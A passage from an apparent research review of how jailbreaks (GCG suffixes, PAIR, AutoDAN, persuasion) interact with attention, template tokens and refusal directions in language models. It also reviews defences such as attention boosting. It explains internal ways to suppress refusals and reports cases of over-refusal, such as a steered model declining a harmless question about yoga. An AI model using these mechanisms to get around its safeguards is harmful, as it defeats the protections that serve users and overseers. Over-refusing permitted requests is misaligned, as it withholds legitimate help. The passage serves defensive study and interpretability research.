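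*Llama 2* (2023) reports a similar problem in early versions of these models, which tended to forget an instruction after a few turns. Meta addressed this with Ghost Attention, which trains the model on dialogues where the instruction appears only at the start but every reply follows it. In one example, where the instruction was to act as Oscar Wilde, the retrained model attended strongly to the instruction for more of the dialogue. Because the training changed the model's behaviour and its attention together, this result can't establish which change caused the other.

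*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* measures the prompt's influence more directly. It compares a model's activations after two different prompts followed by identical text, so any remaining difference must come from the prompts. After $t$ tokens of shared text, the difference shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. At $\alpha = 0.6$, making the text ten times longer reduces the difference to a quarter. If attention were uniform, the same lengthening would reduce a fixed prompt's share of attention to about a tenth when the text is long, so in these tests the prompt's influence faded more slowly than its share of uniform attention would.

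The study also raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel dilution, which stopped or reversed the fading. This is better causal evidence than the dialogue experiment because the text after the prompt stayed the same. It supports the general idea that a prompt loses influence when it loses attention, but the prompts were ordinary sentences and the experiment measured a difference in activations, not refusals. The study calls attention weights alone "a misleading proxy" for how much of the prompt remains.

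### Methods that boost attention to instructions

The methods below increase attention to chosen tokens while a model runs, so they can single out the safety prompt, which Hu and colleagues' Attention Sharpening and DETAM did not do.

The dialogue study's own method, split-softmax, replaces the system prompt's attention share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. At $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.1 becomes 0.32. Split-softmax kept Llama-2-Chat-70B closer to its system prompt, but stronger settings lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked about as well with a small drop in MMLU, and it worked better in later rounds, but it took up much of the input.

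Two newer methods multiply $e^{z}$ for each instruction token by a factor $M$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The instruction's new share is

$$\pi' = \frac{M\pi}{M\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which uses the same $M$ in every head and layer. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which sets a target share of attention and chooses $M$ for each head and token. Where the current share is below the target, $M$ is the target divided by the current share. For a current share of 0.02 and a target of 0.1, $M$ is 5 and the new share is about 0.093.

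Guardieiro and colleagues support their method with a theory in which instructions and the rest of the input act as competing rules. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, boosting multiplies the influence that the competing text needs by

$$\frac{mM + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and $M = 5$, the competing text needs twice as much influence. In a small model trained on logic problems, stronger boosting made it harder for repeated misleading text to override a rule. But the theory assumes that attention determines which rule the model follows, so it isn't evidence that ordinary jailbreaks work by lowering attention.

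### Refusals and false refusals after boosting

Venkateswaran and Contractor most closely tested whether boosting attention to the safety prompt restores refusals. They used WildJailbreak, a benchmark based on jailbreaks from real users, with 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resemble jailbreaks. The safety prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to requests about them. They applied SpotLight to seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with a target attention share of 0.1.

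Refusals of any kind rose by 6.2% on average, and refusals in the exact words of the prompt rose by 9.7%. These are probably relative gains, not percentage points, because the researchers describe a rise of about 4 points on a question-answering test in the same paper as a 10% improvement. The rise in refusals of any kind may therefore be less than 6 points.

In Llama 3.1 8B, exact refusals rose by 28.3%, but refusals of any kind rose by only 9.4%. Many of the new exact refusals presumably replaced refusals that were worded differently, which suggests that the model followed the prompt's format more closely without becoming much safer.

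At this target, answers to harmless requests improved by about 2% on average, though they declined slightly in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. Higher targets made the two models tested refuse more harmful requests, but also answer notably fewer harmless ones. PASTA, an older method that reduces selected heads' attention to everything outside the instruction, made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless request.

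These results show that more attention to a safety prompt can produce more refusals, including some under jailbreaks, but not that the jailbreaks had worked by reducing that attention. As with DETAM, the boost may have done more than restore lost attention, because Venkateswaran and Contractor raised attention to a fixed target rather than to the share the prompt had before the jailbreak. False refusals rose at higher targets, as one would expect if boosting simply strengthens the general push towards refusal that Zheng and colleagues found.

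A model might also refuse because it stops processing the request properly. When Guardieiro and colleagues used SpotLight to make Llama-3-8B sound sad, a target of 0.4 produced a reply that expressed sadness but ignored the user's question about art. With a safety prompt, the same failure could look like a successful defence. InstABoost caused only a small loss of relevance in their tests. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* found that mild boosting had a different side effect, making the model repeat its instructions in the reply.

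Guardieiro and colleagues also report results on jailbreak tasks, where InstABoost scored 0.594, compared with 0.000 for the instruction alone. The score almost certainly counts compliance rather than refusals. Llama-3-8B scored only 0.006 with no instruction, although Srivastava and Panda found that the same model refused 98% of plain harmful requests. Adding a random vector to its activations raised the score to 0.825, and a random vector is unlikely to make a model safer. If the score does count compliance, boosting made the model more likely to follow an instruction that worked against its safety training. Whether boosting protects a model therefore depends on who chooses the text to boost.

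## Blocking the attention paths that a jailbreak uses

To find out which attention a jailbreak relies on, researchers can leave the jailbreak in place and use attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from attending to other chosen tokens. Boosting attention shows only what extra attention can do to a model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced attention knockout to study how models retrieve facts.

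### How attention knockout works

A researcher first chooses a set of tokens, the tokens they should be blocked from attending to, and the layers in which to block them. The model then runs on the full prompt, and the researcher replaces each head's raw attention score for a blocked pair in those layers with minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the softmax gives that pair a weight of 0. The rest of the model runs as usual. If the reply changes, the original reply probably depended on information that passed between those tokens.

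Blocking attention to a token gives stronger evidence than measuring its attention weight because it tests the token's influence directly. A token can receive a high weight and contribute almost nothing, as attention sinks usually do, and blocking it would then make little difference. Blocking also leaves the prompt unchanged, so differences in wording and length can't explain the result, as they can in a comparison of two prompts.

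Knockout can miss an important path. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* warns that when researchers block attention between two positions at one layer, information may already have passed between them in an earlier layer. This leakage can lead researchers to underestimate a path's importance, but not to overestimate it.

Blocking also changes the weights that remain, because they must still sum to 1. If the blocked tokens had a share $b$ of a head's attention, every other weight grows to

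$$\alpha_j' = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-b}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the adversarial context and 0.2 to the harmful request. Blocking the adversarial context removes whatever it contributed and also raises the request's share to 0.4. If refusals return, either change could be the reason.

### From the suffix to the template tokens

Chat software wraps every message in fixed markers. The template tokens follow the user's message, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. Llama 3 has five of them, including the word "assistant". They are the same for every request and aren't part of the safety prompt or the harmful request. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last template token.

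*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested whether GCG works through the template tokens. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, the study blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, the string that GCG adds after the request. The attacks then largely failed. Activation patching on 300 pairs of prompts also suggested that GCG works through these tokens.

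Blocking only the template tokens from attending to the suffix was enough to stop the attack, even though the tokens of the reply could still attend to it. Most of the suffix's effect therefore seems to pass through a handful of tokens before the model writes anything. Blocking every later token would have been less informative, because the model would in effect see the bare request with a gap after it, and it would predictably refuse.

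All 1,000 prompts had already succeeded, so any disturbance to the model could only lower the success rate, which was also a problem in Hu and colleagues' test of Attention Sharpening. The study's other measurements help with this problem because they show how strongly each suffix acts on the template tokens.

The study defines a dominance score, which measures how much of what attention adds to the template tokens comes from the suffix. Like Kobayashi and colleagues' formula, the score accounts for both the attention weights and the vectors that heads copy.

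Some suffixes work for only a few harmful requests, while others work for many that were not used to find them. Suffixes with higher dominance scores tended to work for more requests. The correlation was 0.55 on Gemma2-2B and 0.62 on Qwen2.5, so dominance accounts for only about a third of the variation between suffixes. Comparing separate suffixes is still more informative than AttnGCG's curves over the steps of an attack.

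The study also built a mitigation that scales down the dominant contributions to the template tokens. According to the text, this cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 10, but the published table supports a range of about 2.5 to 6.4. At the table's range, an attack that worked for half of all requests would work for between 8% and 20%. The mitigation also slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

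The mitigation is in one respect better evidence than the knockout, because it scales contributions after the softmax and so does not shift attention from the suffix to the request. In the earlier example, reducing the suffix's weight from 0.5 to 0.05 after the softmax would leave the request's weight at 0.2. Attack success still fell, so at least part of GCG's effect must come from what the suffix contributes. This argument holds strictly only within a layer, since changed template tokens may attend differently in the next one.

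It is less clear how far these findings extend to other attacks, or even to GCG on other models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* found GCG ineffective on both of its models, so it took its suffixes from another source.

### Controls for a knockout

Blocking a model's attention may stop harmful replies because it damages the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a study of prefills, used several controls for this. A prefill is text that someone else writes at the start of the model's reply, here a few words of agreement. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

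When Kwon blocked the early tokens of the reply from attending to the prefill, refusals rose by 21 percentage points (confidence interval 12 to 30). Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text did not have this effect, so the increase must depend on which text those tokens could not attend to.

Another control used a base model, which is trained to continue text but has had no safety training. The same knockout cut harmful content in its output from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefill can't have worked by suppressing a trained tendency to refuse, because a base model has none. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly because language models continue whatever text they are given. A suffix might work in a similar way, and running the suffix knockout on a base model would help test this.

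Harmful content fell by more than half in a model with no safety training, so a fall in attack success doesn't by itself mean that a knockout has reactivated a safety mechanism.

Activation patching needs the same care. When Kwon replaced the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts, every refusal came back, but the average from harmless prompts had the same effect. The replacement had disrupted the continuation of the prefill, and the model then went back to refusing. Without the harmless comparison, the first result would have looked like strong evidence that restoring information about harm restores refusal.

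The study has one author, used small models for most of its experiments, and detected refusals by matching phrases. A separate check found coherent harmful content in 94% of the non-refusing replies produced under attack, so the main effect is probably not an artifact of phrase matching.

### The refusal direction

Blocking attention between tokens shows which tokens matter, but not what information passes between them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) provides a way to measure part of that information.

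They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the template tokens. At every layer and template position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Each subtraction gives a vector that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". They then tested these vectors on further instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour the least.

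The direction of this vector is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found that removing it from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, while adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The results held in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

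This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activations and observed the replies, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might not correspond to anything with a simple name.

A safety prompt can still have an effect after the refusal direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed it from Llama-2 7B and tested the altered model on HarmBench. The model gave harmful replies to 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with Meta's default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, the rates were 74.8% without the prompt and 79.2% with it. Further analysis suggested that the content of the prompts explains only part of this difference between the two model families. Still, a jailbreak that suppressed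 the refusal direction in Llama-2 would not necessarily overcome the safety prompt too.

### One suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat

Arditi and colleagues then tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. They used 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B Chat normally refuses and one suffix that works on this model. They ran the model on each request by itself, with the suffix added, and with a new random string of the same length added instead.

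For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, which shows how closely the two align. The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with the random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped sharply, to about the level of harmless instructions.

To find the source of the drop, they projected each attention head's output onto the refusal direction and selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, the heads attended more to the suffix and less to the request than when a random string was added, and they contributed less to the refusal direction.

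The random strings make this better evidence than most of the measurements discussed so far. They control for length, and for the likelihood that heads chosen for their unusually high contributions would contribute somewhat less in any new set of prompts. The heads are also better chosen than those with the highest Safety Attention Scores, because Arditi and colleagues selected them by their effect on a direction known to influence refusal.

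But the analysis covers only one small model and one suffix, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Using 128 requests makes the estimate for that suffix more precise but doesn't show whether other suffixes work the same way. The researchers also observed the shift in attention without reversing it to see whether the heads' contributions recovered.

### Safety decisions in the template tokens

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that whether chat models refuse depends too heavily on the template tokens. They studied six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

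The researchers paired harmful instructions with harmless ones that had the same number of tokens and compared each head's attention at the last input token. When the instruction was harmful, many heads shifted attention away from it and towards the template. One head in Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a harmless request about green tea, but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

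This complicates the claim that attention to the request keeps a model safe. These harmful instructions contained no jailbreak, yet some heads attended to them less than to harmless ones. The result doesn't directly contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks lower attention to the request, because they compared the same request with and without a jailbreak. But low attention to the request at the last input token can evidently be part of how a model recognises harm.

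Leong and colleagues tested this with activation patching. While the model processed a harmful instruction, they replaced the value vectors that attention heads copy with those from the matching harmless instruction. They patched either the instruction's tokens or the template's, but not both. They started with the heads that mattered most and gradually added the others. To avoid generating thousands of replies, they estimated the model's tendency to comply from its final activation, using a linear classifier that was 98.7% accurate on average.

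Replacing the template's vectors in a few heads moved this estimate a long way towards compliance. Replacing the instruction's vectors had little effect, and in most models a large gap remained even with more heads patched. The template's wording is the same for every request, so the template tokens must have picked up the relevant information from the instruction in earlier layers. The last token then relies on that information more than on the instruction itself.

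The researchers also replaced the template's vectors while the models wrote full replies to HarmBench requests. This made the models comply about as often as they did under established jailbreaks, and in some cases more often, without any adversarial context or change to the text of the request.

Jailbreaks also seem to change the template tokens' activations. In Llama-3-8B, Leong and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks from PAIR and from a method that generates suffixes, using classifiers to label these activations as harmful or harmless. In failed attacks, few looked harmful in the early layers, but the proportion rose sharply in the middle layers and reached roughly the level for ordinary harmful requests. In successful attacks, it rose only slightly. Most of the attention studies did not compare successes with failures. The result doesn't show why the proportion stayed low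 in successful attacks, though. The template tokens may have attended too little to the request, or something in the adversarial context may have overridden it.

Leong and colleagues built a defence that checks each token of the reply for signs of harm and, when it finds them, adds harm-related activation to trigger a refusal.

| Model | Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
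|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Hand-written role-play | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Generated suffixes | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PAIR | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Hand-written role-play | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Generated suffixes | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6% | 16.2% |

The defence reacts to harmful content in the reply, so it would probably work regardless of why the model complied. It is useful, but we learn little from it about how the jailbreaks worked. Leong and colleagues call it a proof of concept because the model still relies on the template, and they don't claim that every safety-trained model has this weakness.

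Other fixed text just before the reply can play a similar role. Interventions in *When Thinking Backfires* confirmed that the attention heads attending to an empty reasoning section support refusal. The most influential heads were in the lower layers.

Template tokens also come after the safety prompt, so they may be one of the indirect routes through which information from the prompt reaches the reply. The Safety Attention Score counts only direct attention, so it would not measure this.

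### Added influence and lost attention

Tokens can't attend to later ones, so adding a jailbreak suffix doesn't change the vectors for the safety prompt or the harmful request that come before it. The suffix can only act through the tokens that follow it, which are the template and the reply. It can add information to those tokens' vectors, or reduce how much those tokens attend to the request and the safety prompt.

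Both effects appear in the output of a single head. Let $\alpha_R$ be the request's attention share at one of the later tokens before the suffix is added, and let $\alpha_R'$ and $\alpha_S'$ be the shares of the request and the suffix afterwards. Let $p_R$ and $p_S$ be the average amounts that the two texts push along the refusal direction per unit of attention. If attention within the request keeps the same proportions, and the rest of the input contributes the same as before, the head's push towards refusal changes by

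$$\underbrace{(\alpha_R' - \alpha_R)\,p_R}_{\text{lost attention}} + \underbrace{\alpha_S'\,p_S}_{\text{added influence}}$$

Suppose a head's attention to the request falls from 0.6 to 0.2, its attention to the suffix rises by 0.4, and $p_R$ is 10. The request's push towards refusal then falls from 6 to 2. If the suffix contributes nothing along the refusal direction ($p_S = 0$), the whole change is due to lost attention to the request. If $p_S$ is −10, the suffix subtracts another 4, so the combined push is −2, which is against refusal. Measuring attention cannot distinguish these cases because the attention weights are the same in both.

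Arditi and colleagues plot the heads' total contributions and their attention shares separately, so the split between the two terms is unknown. Calculating it would need no new experiment beyond saving the value vectors, so it is a pity that they did not publish it.

More direct evidence for added influence comes from the mitigation in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* and from *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026), which found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are the largest effects across several models and attacks, so typical effects were presumably smaller.

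Unlike ordinary attention sinks, which contribute very little, sinks in suffixes alter the model's activations along the refusal direction and gradually suppress that direction from layer to layer. The changes in success rate are harder to interpret, because weakening a sink before the softmax would both reduce this added influence and return attention to the request.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) traces the activation of individual heads back to the tokens they attend to, and compares heads that jailbreaks suppress with heads that stay active. The harmful request contributed about equally to both groups, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations. The text added by the attack had a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the active ones.

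This suggests that the added text, and not a weaker response to the request, separates the two groups. But the attribution does not fully separate added influence from lost attention. It gives token $k$ the score

$$z_k = A_k\,\frac{v_k \cdot r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $A_k$ is the token's attention weight, $v_k \cdot r$ is what the head reads from it along a chosen direction, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the head's baseline mean and standard deviation. A token that carries nothing along that direction scores $-A_k\mu/\sigma$. If $\mu$ is positive, such a token gets a negative score simply for taking up attention. Some of the apparent suppression could therefore be lost attention under another name. The comparison is also between groups of heads during an attack, so it would not reveal a fall in the request's contribution that affected both groups equally.

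Evidence that lost attention is a cause is weaker. The shift that Arditi and colleagues observed fits both explanations. The best support from an intervention comes from DETAM, which raised attention to the request and restored refusals. But raising attention to the request also takes attention from the adversarial context, which reduces whatever that context contributes. A knockout changes the same two things by blocking attention to the adversarial context.

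No study has isolated the effect of lost attention by lowering attention to the request or the safety prompt as much as a jailbreak does, without adding anything that pushes the model towards compliance. Two experiments without jailbreaks come close, and both found little effect. Srivastava and Panda zeroed the heads that attended most to the system prompt, and the models still refused. Leong and colleagues replaced what the heads read from the harmful instruction with harmless content, and the estimated tendency to comply hardly changed as long as the template tokens kept their information. However, neither experiment reduced the template tokens' own attention to the request in earlier layers, where they pick up that information. If lost attention does cause jailbreaks, it most likely does so at this step.

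## Harm recognition that survives a successful jailbreak

If a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the harmful request, the model may comply because it never recognized the harm, or it may recognize the harm and comply anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers look for signs of harm recognition in the model's activations during successful jailbreaks. They usually find some, although the signal is often weaker than for a plain harmful request, and the results depend on the attack and on what they measure.

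### What a probe can show

Much of this work relies on probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A researcher runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, records the activation vector $a$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

is high for the harmful prompts and low for the others. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations contain information that separates the two groups.

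A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A probe could also learn to tell French prompts from English ones, which wouldn't show that the language affects refusals. The information may also not concern harm. If all the harmful examples are jailbreaks and all the harmless ones are ordinary questions, a probe can succeed by detecting role-play or odd formatting.

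Probes detect jailbreaks well. *AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token and averaged the 16 most accurate probes. On Llama-2-13B, this average reached a mean accuracy of 92% over 13 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, about the same as asking GPT-5-mini to classify them. Song and colleagues attribute half of the performance to their training data. The probes also worked on "uncensored" versions of the models, which developers had tuned to be helpful without safety constraints, so the signal can't depend entirely on safety training.

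Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used a classifier to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts in eight models, including GPT-J, a base model, and Mamba, which has no attention heads. Their jailbreaks were mostly role-play and similar instructions, with no GCG or PAIR, so the classifier may partly detect a style of writing. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two groups separate well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak.

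### Suppressed heads and active heads

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, the source of the attribution formula in the previous section, studies only successful jailbreaks. The researchers started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept those where the model refused the bare request but complied with the jailbreak, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR.

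They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it back through the model's weights to find what each earlier attention head would have to output to contribute to it. A head's activation is how far its output at the end of the prompt points in the direction found for that head. In Llama-3-8B, 118 of the 416 heads they examined clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Successful jailbreaks made little difference to the activation of 80 of these heads, lowered it in 21 and raised it in 17. In Llama-2-7B, they made little difference in 43 heads, lowered activation in 20 and raised it in 19. Most of the heads with lowered activation were in the first four layers, while those with raised activation were mainly in layers 5 to 12.

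The study presents the heads with raised activation as evidence that recognition of harm survives, but these heads may be reacting to something typical of jailbreak text rather than to the harm. They responded more strongly to the jailbreak than to the same request alone, and much of that response came from the text the attack added. Putting harmless requests into the same adversarial contexts would help test this, because heads that detect harm should then remain inactive. The heads that jailbreaks barely affected are better evidence, since their activation depended less on the added text.

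To test the suppressed heads, the researchers altered their output while the models read plain harmful requests, which the models had almost always refused. They subtracted a vector from the output to push it away from refusal. They call this an ablation, although it doesn't remove the output. Altering eight of the heads raised the attack success rate to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Altering all the suppressed heads raised it to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for the same number of random heads.

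So a few early heads can control whether these models refuse. Srivastava and Panda had zeroed 20 heads in Llama-3-8B and lost only one refusal, but they chose heads by their attention to the system prompt, and zeroing a head doesn't push it against refusal as this experiment did. That push may be stronger than anything a jailbreak does, so the experiment can't show that jailbreaks work by suppressing these heads. Setting each head's output to the value it has during a real jailbreak would be a fairer test. The researchers who ran the experiment claim only that suppression is enough to cause compliance, and that real attacks may also work in other ways.

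They then suppressed the heads with raised activation during successful jailbreaks and measured the average size of the activations in later layers:

| Input | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.397 | 0.0086 |
| Successful jailbreak | 0.222 | 0.0062 |
| Successful jailbreak, heads suppressed | 0.181 | 0.0053 |

Suppressing the heads reduced the activations by 18% and 14%, so these heads account for only part of what remained after the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks had already reduced the activations by 44% and 28%, leaving them considerably weaker than for a plain harmful request. It is hard to say how much of the remaining activation is a harm signal, because the measure ignores sign and counts a push away from refusal as much as a push towards it. The researchers don't report whether the replies changed when the heads were suppressed.

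A detector built from a wider set of these activations provides more practical evidence, and it needs no training beyond choosing the activations that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, the detector scored 0.907 at identifying harmful prompts, where 1 is perfect, while the refusals of a 7B Qwen model scored 0.483. The model complied with many prompts that the detector identified as harmful from the model's own activations. On Llama-2-7B, however, the detector did no better than the model's refusals (0.880 against 0.885).

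### Seven attacks on five models

He, Wang and colleagues reported a less reassuring result in *JailbreakScope* (2026). They studied seven classes of attack on three Llama and two Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To train their probes, they took 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 turn each into a similar harmless one, such as a question about protecting personal information instead of stealing it. From around layer 10 onwards in Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate on held-out requests.

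These probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but this may not mean much because the probes were less accurate there than in later layers. In the later layers of Llama-2-7B, three attacks that hide the request in fiction, code or another task (DeepInception, CodeChameleon and ReNeLLM) still looked safe, while AutoDAN and PAIR looked harmful right up to the final layers.

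The researchers also looked for the attention heads that contribute most directly to the first word of the reply. In Llama-2-7B, a head in layer 21 (the refusal head) pushed towards words like "sorry", and a head in layer 26 (the agreement head) pushed towards agreement. The table shows how active each head was under each attack. A value of 1 is the head's normal level, measured on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

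| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Refusal head | Agreement head | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (harmful request) | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0% |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 24% |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 30% |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 23% |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 | 37% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | 41% |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 | 26% |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 36% |

The results in He et al. don't support their conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head fully active in Llama-2-7B, and four of the seven attacks left it at 0.98 or higher in Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly activated the agreement head in Llama-2-7B. The attacks evidently don't share a single mechanism involving these two heads.

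Across individual prompts, the shift in the two heads correlated with the probe's safety score for the prompt, with coefficients from 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation is expected because the two measures partly track the same quantity. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on words such as "Sure" and "Sorry", which they obtained from the probes' directions, and the heads' outputs become part of the later-layer activations that the probes take as input. Without an intervention on the heads, the correlation can't show that one measure causes the other to change.

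They found that prompts whose replies began with a refusal and then complied scored higher on the harm probe than other prompts with a similar shift in the two heads. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active for the first few words and then became inactive as the model began to help. The harm signal at the end of the prompt may therefore reflect the apology the model is about to write. If so, it is weak evidence that the model still registers harm when it starts to comply.

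### Where the two studies disagree

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* concludes that harm signals survive in the middle layers, while He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks make harmful prompts look safe. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. The first study does not name the attacks that looked safe throughout Llama-2-7B. Both studies included AutoDAN and PAIR, and both found that signs of harm remained under them.

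The studies also disagree on whether the important heads are in early or late layers, but they searched differently. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* examined only the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B and the first 15 of Llama-2-7B, so it couldn't have found a head in layer 21. He et al. measured only direct contributions to the output, which gives a low score to an early head that works through later layers. Suppressing early heads might change the late ones. One more experiment could test this by suppressing the early heads and measuring whether the refusal head in layer 21 becomes less active.

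### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Both studies may be measuring refusal more than harm. The first explicitly uses the refusal direction. The second uses probes trained on harm, but the directions of two of its three kinds of probe correspond to "Sure" and "Sorry". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different tokens.

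They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token, in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

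Here $h$ is the request's activation vector and each $\mu$ is an average. A positive score means the request looks more like a refused harmful one.

The model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so its mistakes help show whether a hidden state reflects harm or refusal. These mistakes are the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, their hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that it answered resembled a harmless one.

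The template tokens also affect behaviour. When the researchers removed them, refusals of plain harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B and from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B. This supports Leong and colleagues' view that models rely on the template when they refuse.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. To each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the activations for harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No".

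The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm. The second result is weaker evidence because "No" is itself a kind of refusal. The refusal direction might raise the judged harm but also push the model towards saying "No", which would hide the increase. Asking the question both ways round, so that "No" sometimes means the request is harmful, would separate these effects.

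### Harm signals in successful jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues then used the average score over all layers at the end of the instruction to label prompts that had jailbroken the models. The table gives the percentage of these prompts still labeled harmful.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
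| Qwen2-7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Under GCG attacks, these models seem to have represented the request as harmful but still complied. That fits the knockout experiment on Gemma2-2B, in which GCG acted mainly through the template tokens. It also fits Leong and colleagues' finding that successful attacks on Llama-3-8B looked much less harmful at those tokens than failed ones.

Persuasion is different because it rewrites the harmful request. In Llama-2-7B, most of the successful prompts looked harmless. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, recognised none of them as harmful either, so the rewriting may have removed much of the visible harm. The success labels came from keyword matching, so some of these prompts may not have been real jailbreaks. Template-based attacks were harder to classify in Qwen2-7B than in the Llama models, so a result for one class of attack doesn't necessarily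 carry over to another model.

These results count against the version of the attention account in which the model never takes in the harmful request. If the end of the user's message already carries a harm signal, the model has attended to the request enough to register the harm. The results don't rule out a version in which the model loses track of the harm later, at the template tokens, which have to pick up that signal and turn it into a refusal.

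A further experiment complicates the division between the two positions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of the instruction hardly changed. The researchers report similar results for the refusal representation. If that signal also stays much the same when a model stops refusing, it can't be the only thing that determines whether the model refuses.

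### Safety scores and attack success

This leaves open how much of the harm signal survives once the adversarial context is controlled for. The best test is to compare harmful and harmless requests inside the same kind of context, as Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and gave each to Llama-3.1-8B both on its own and inside an adversarial context, using five kinds of context equally often for both groups.

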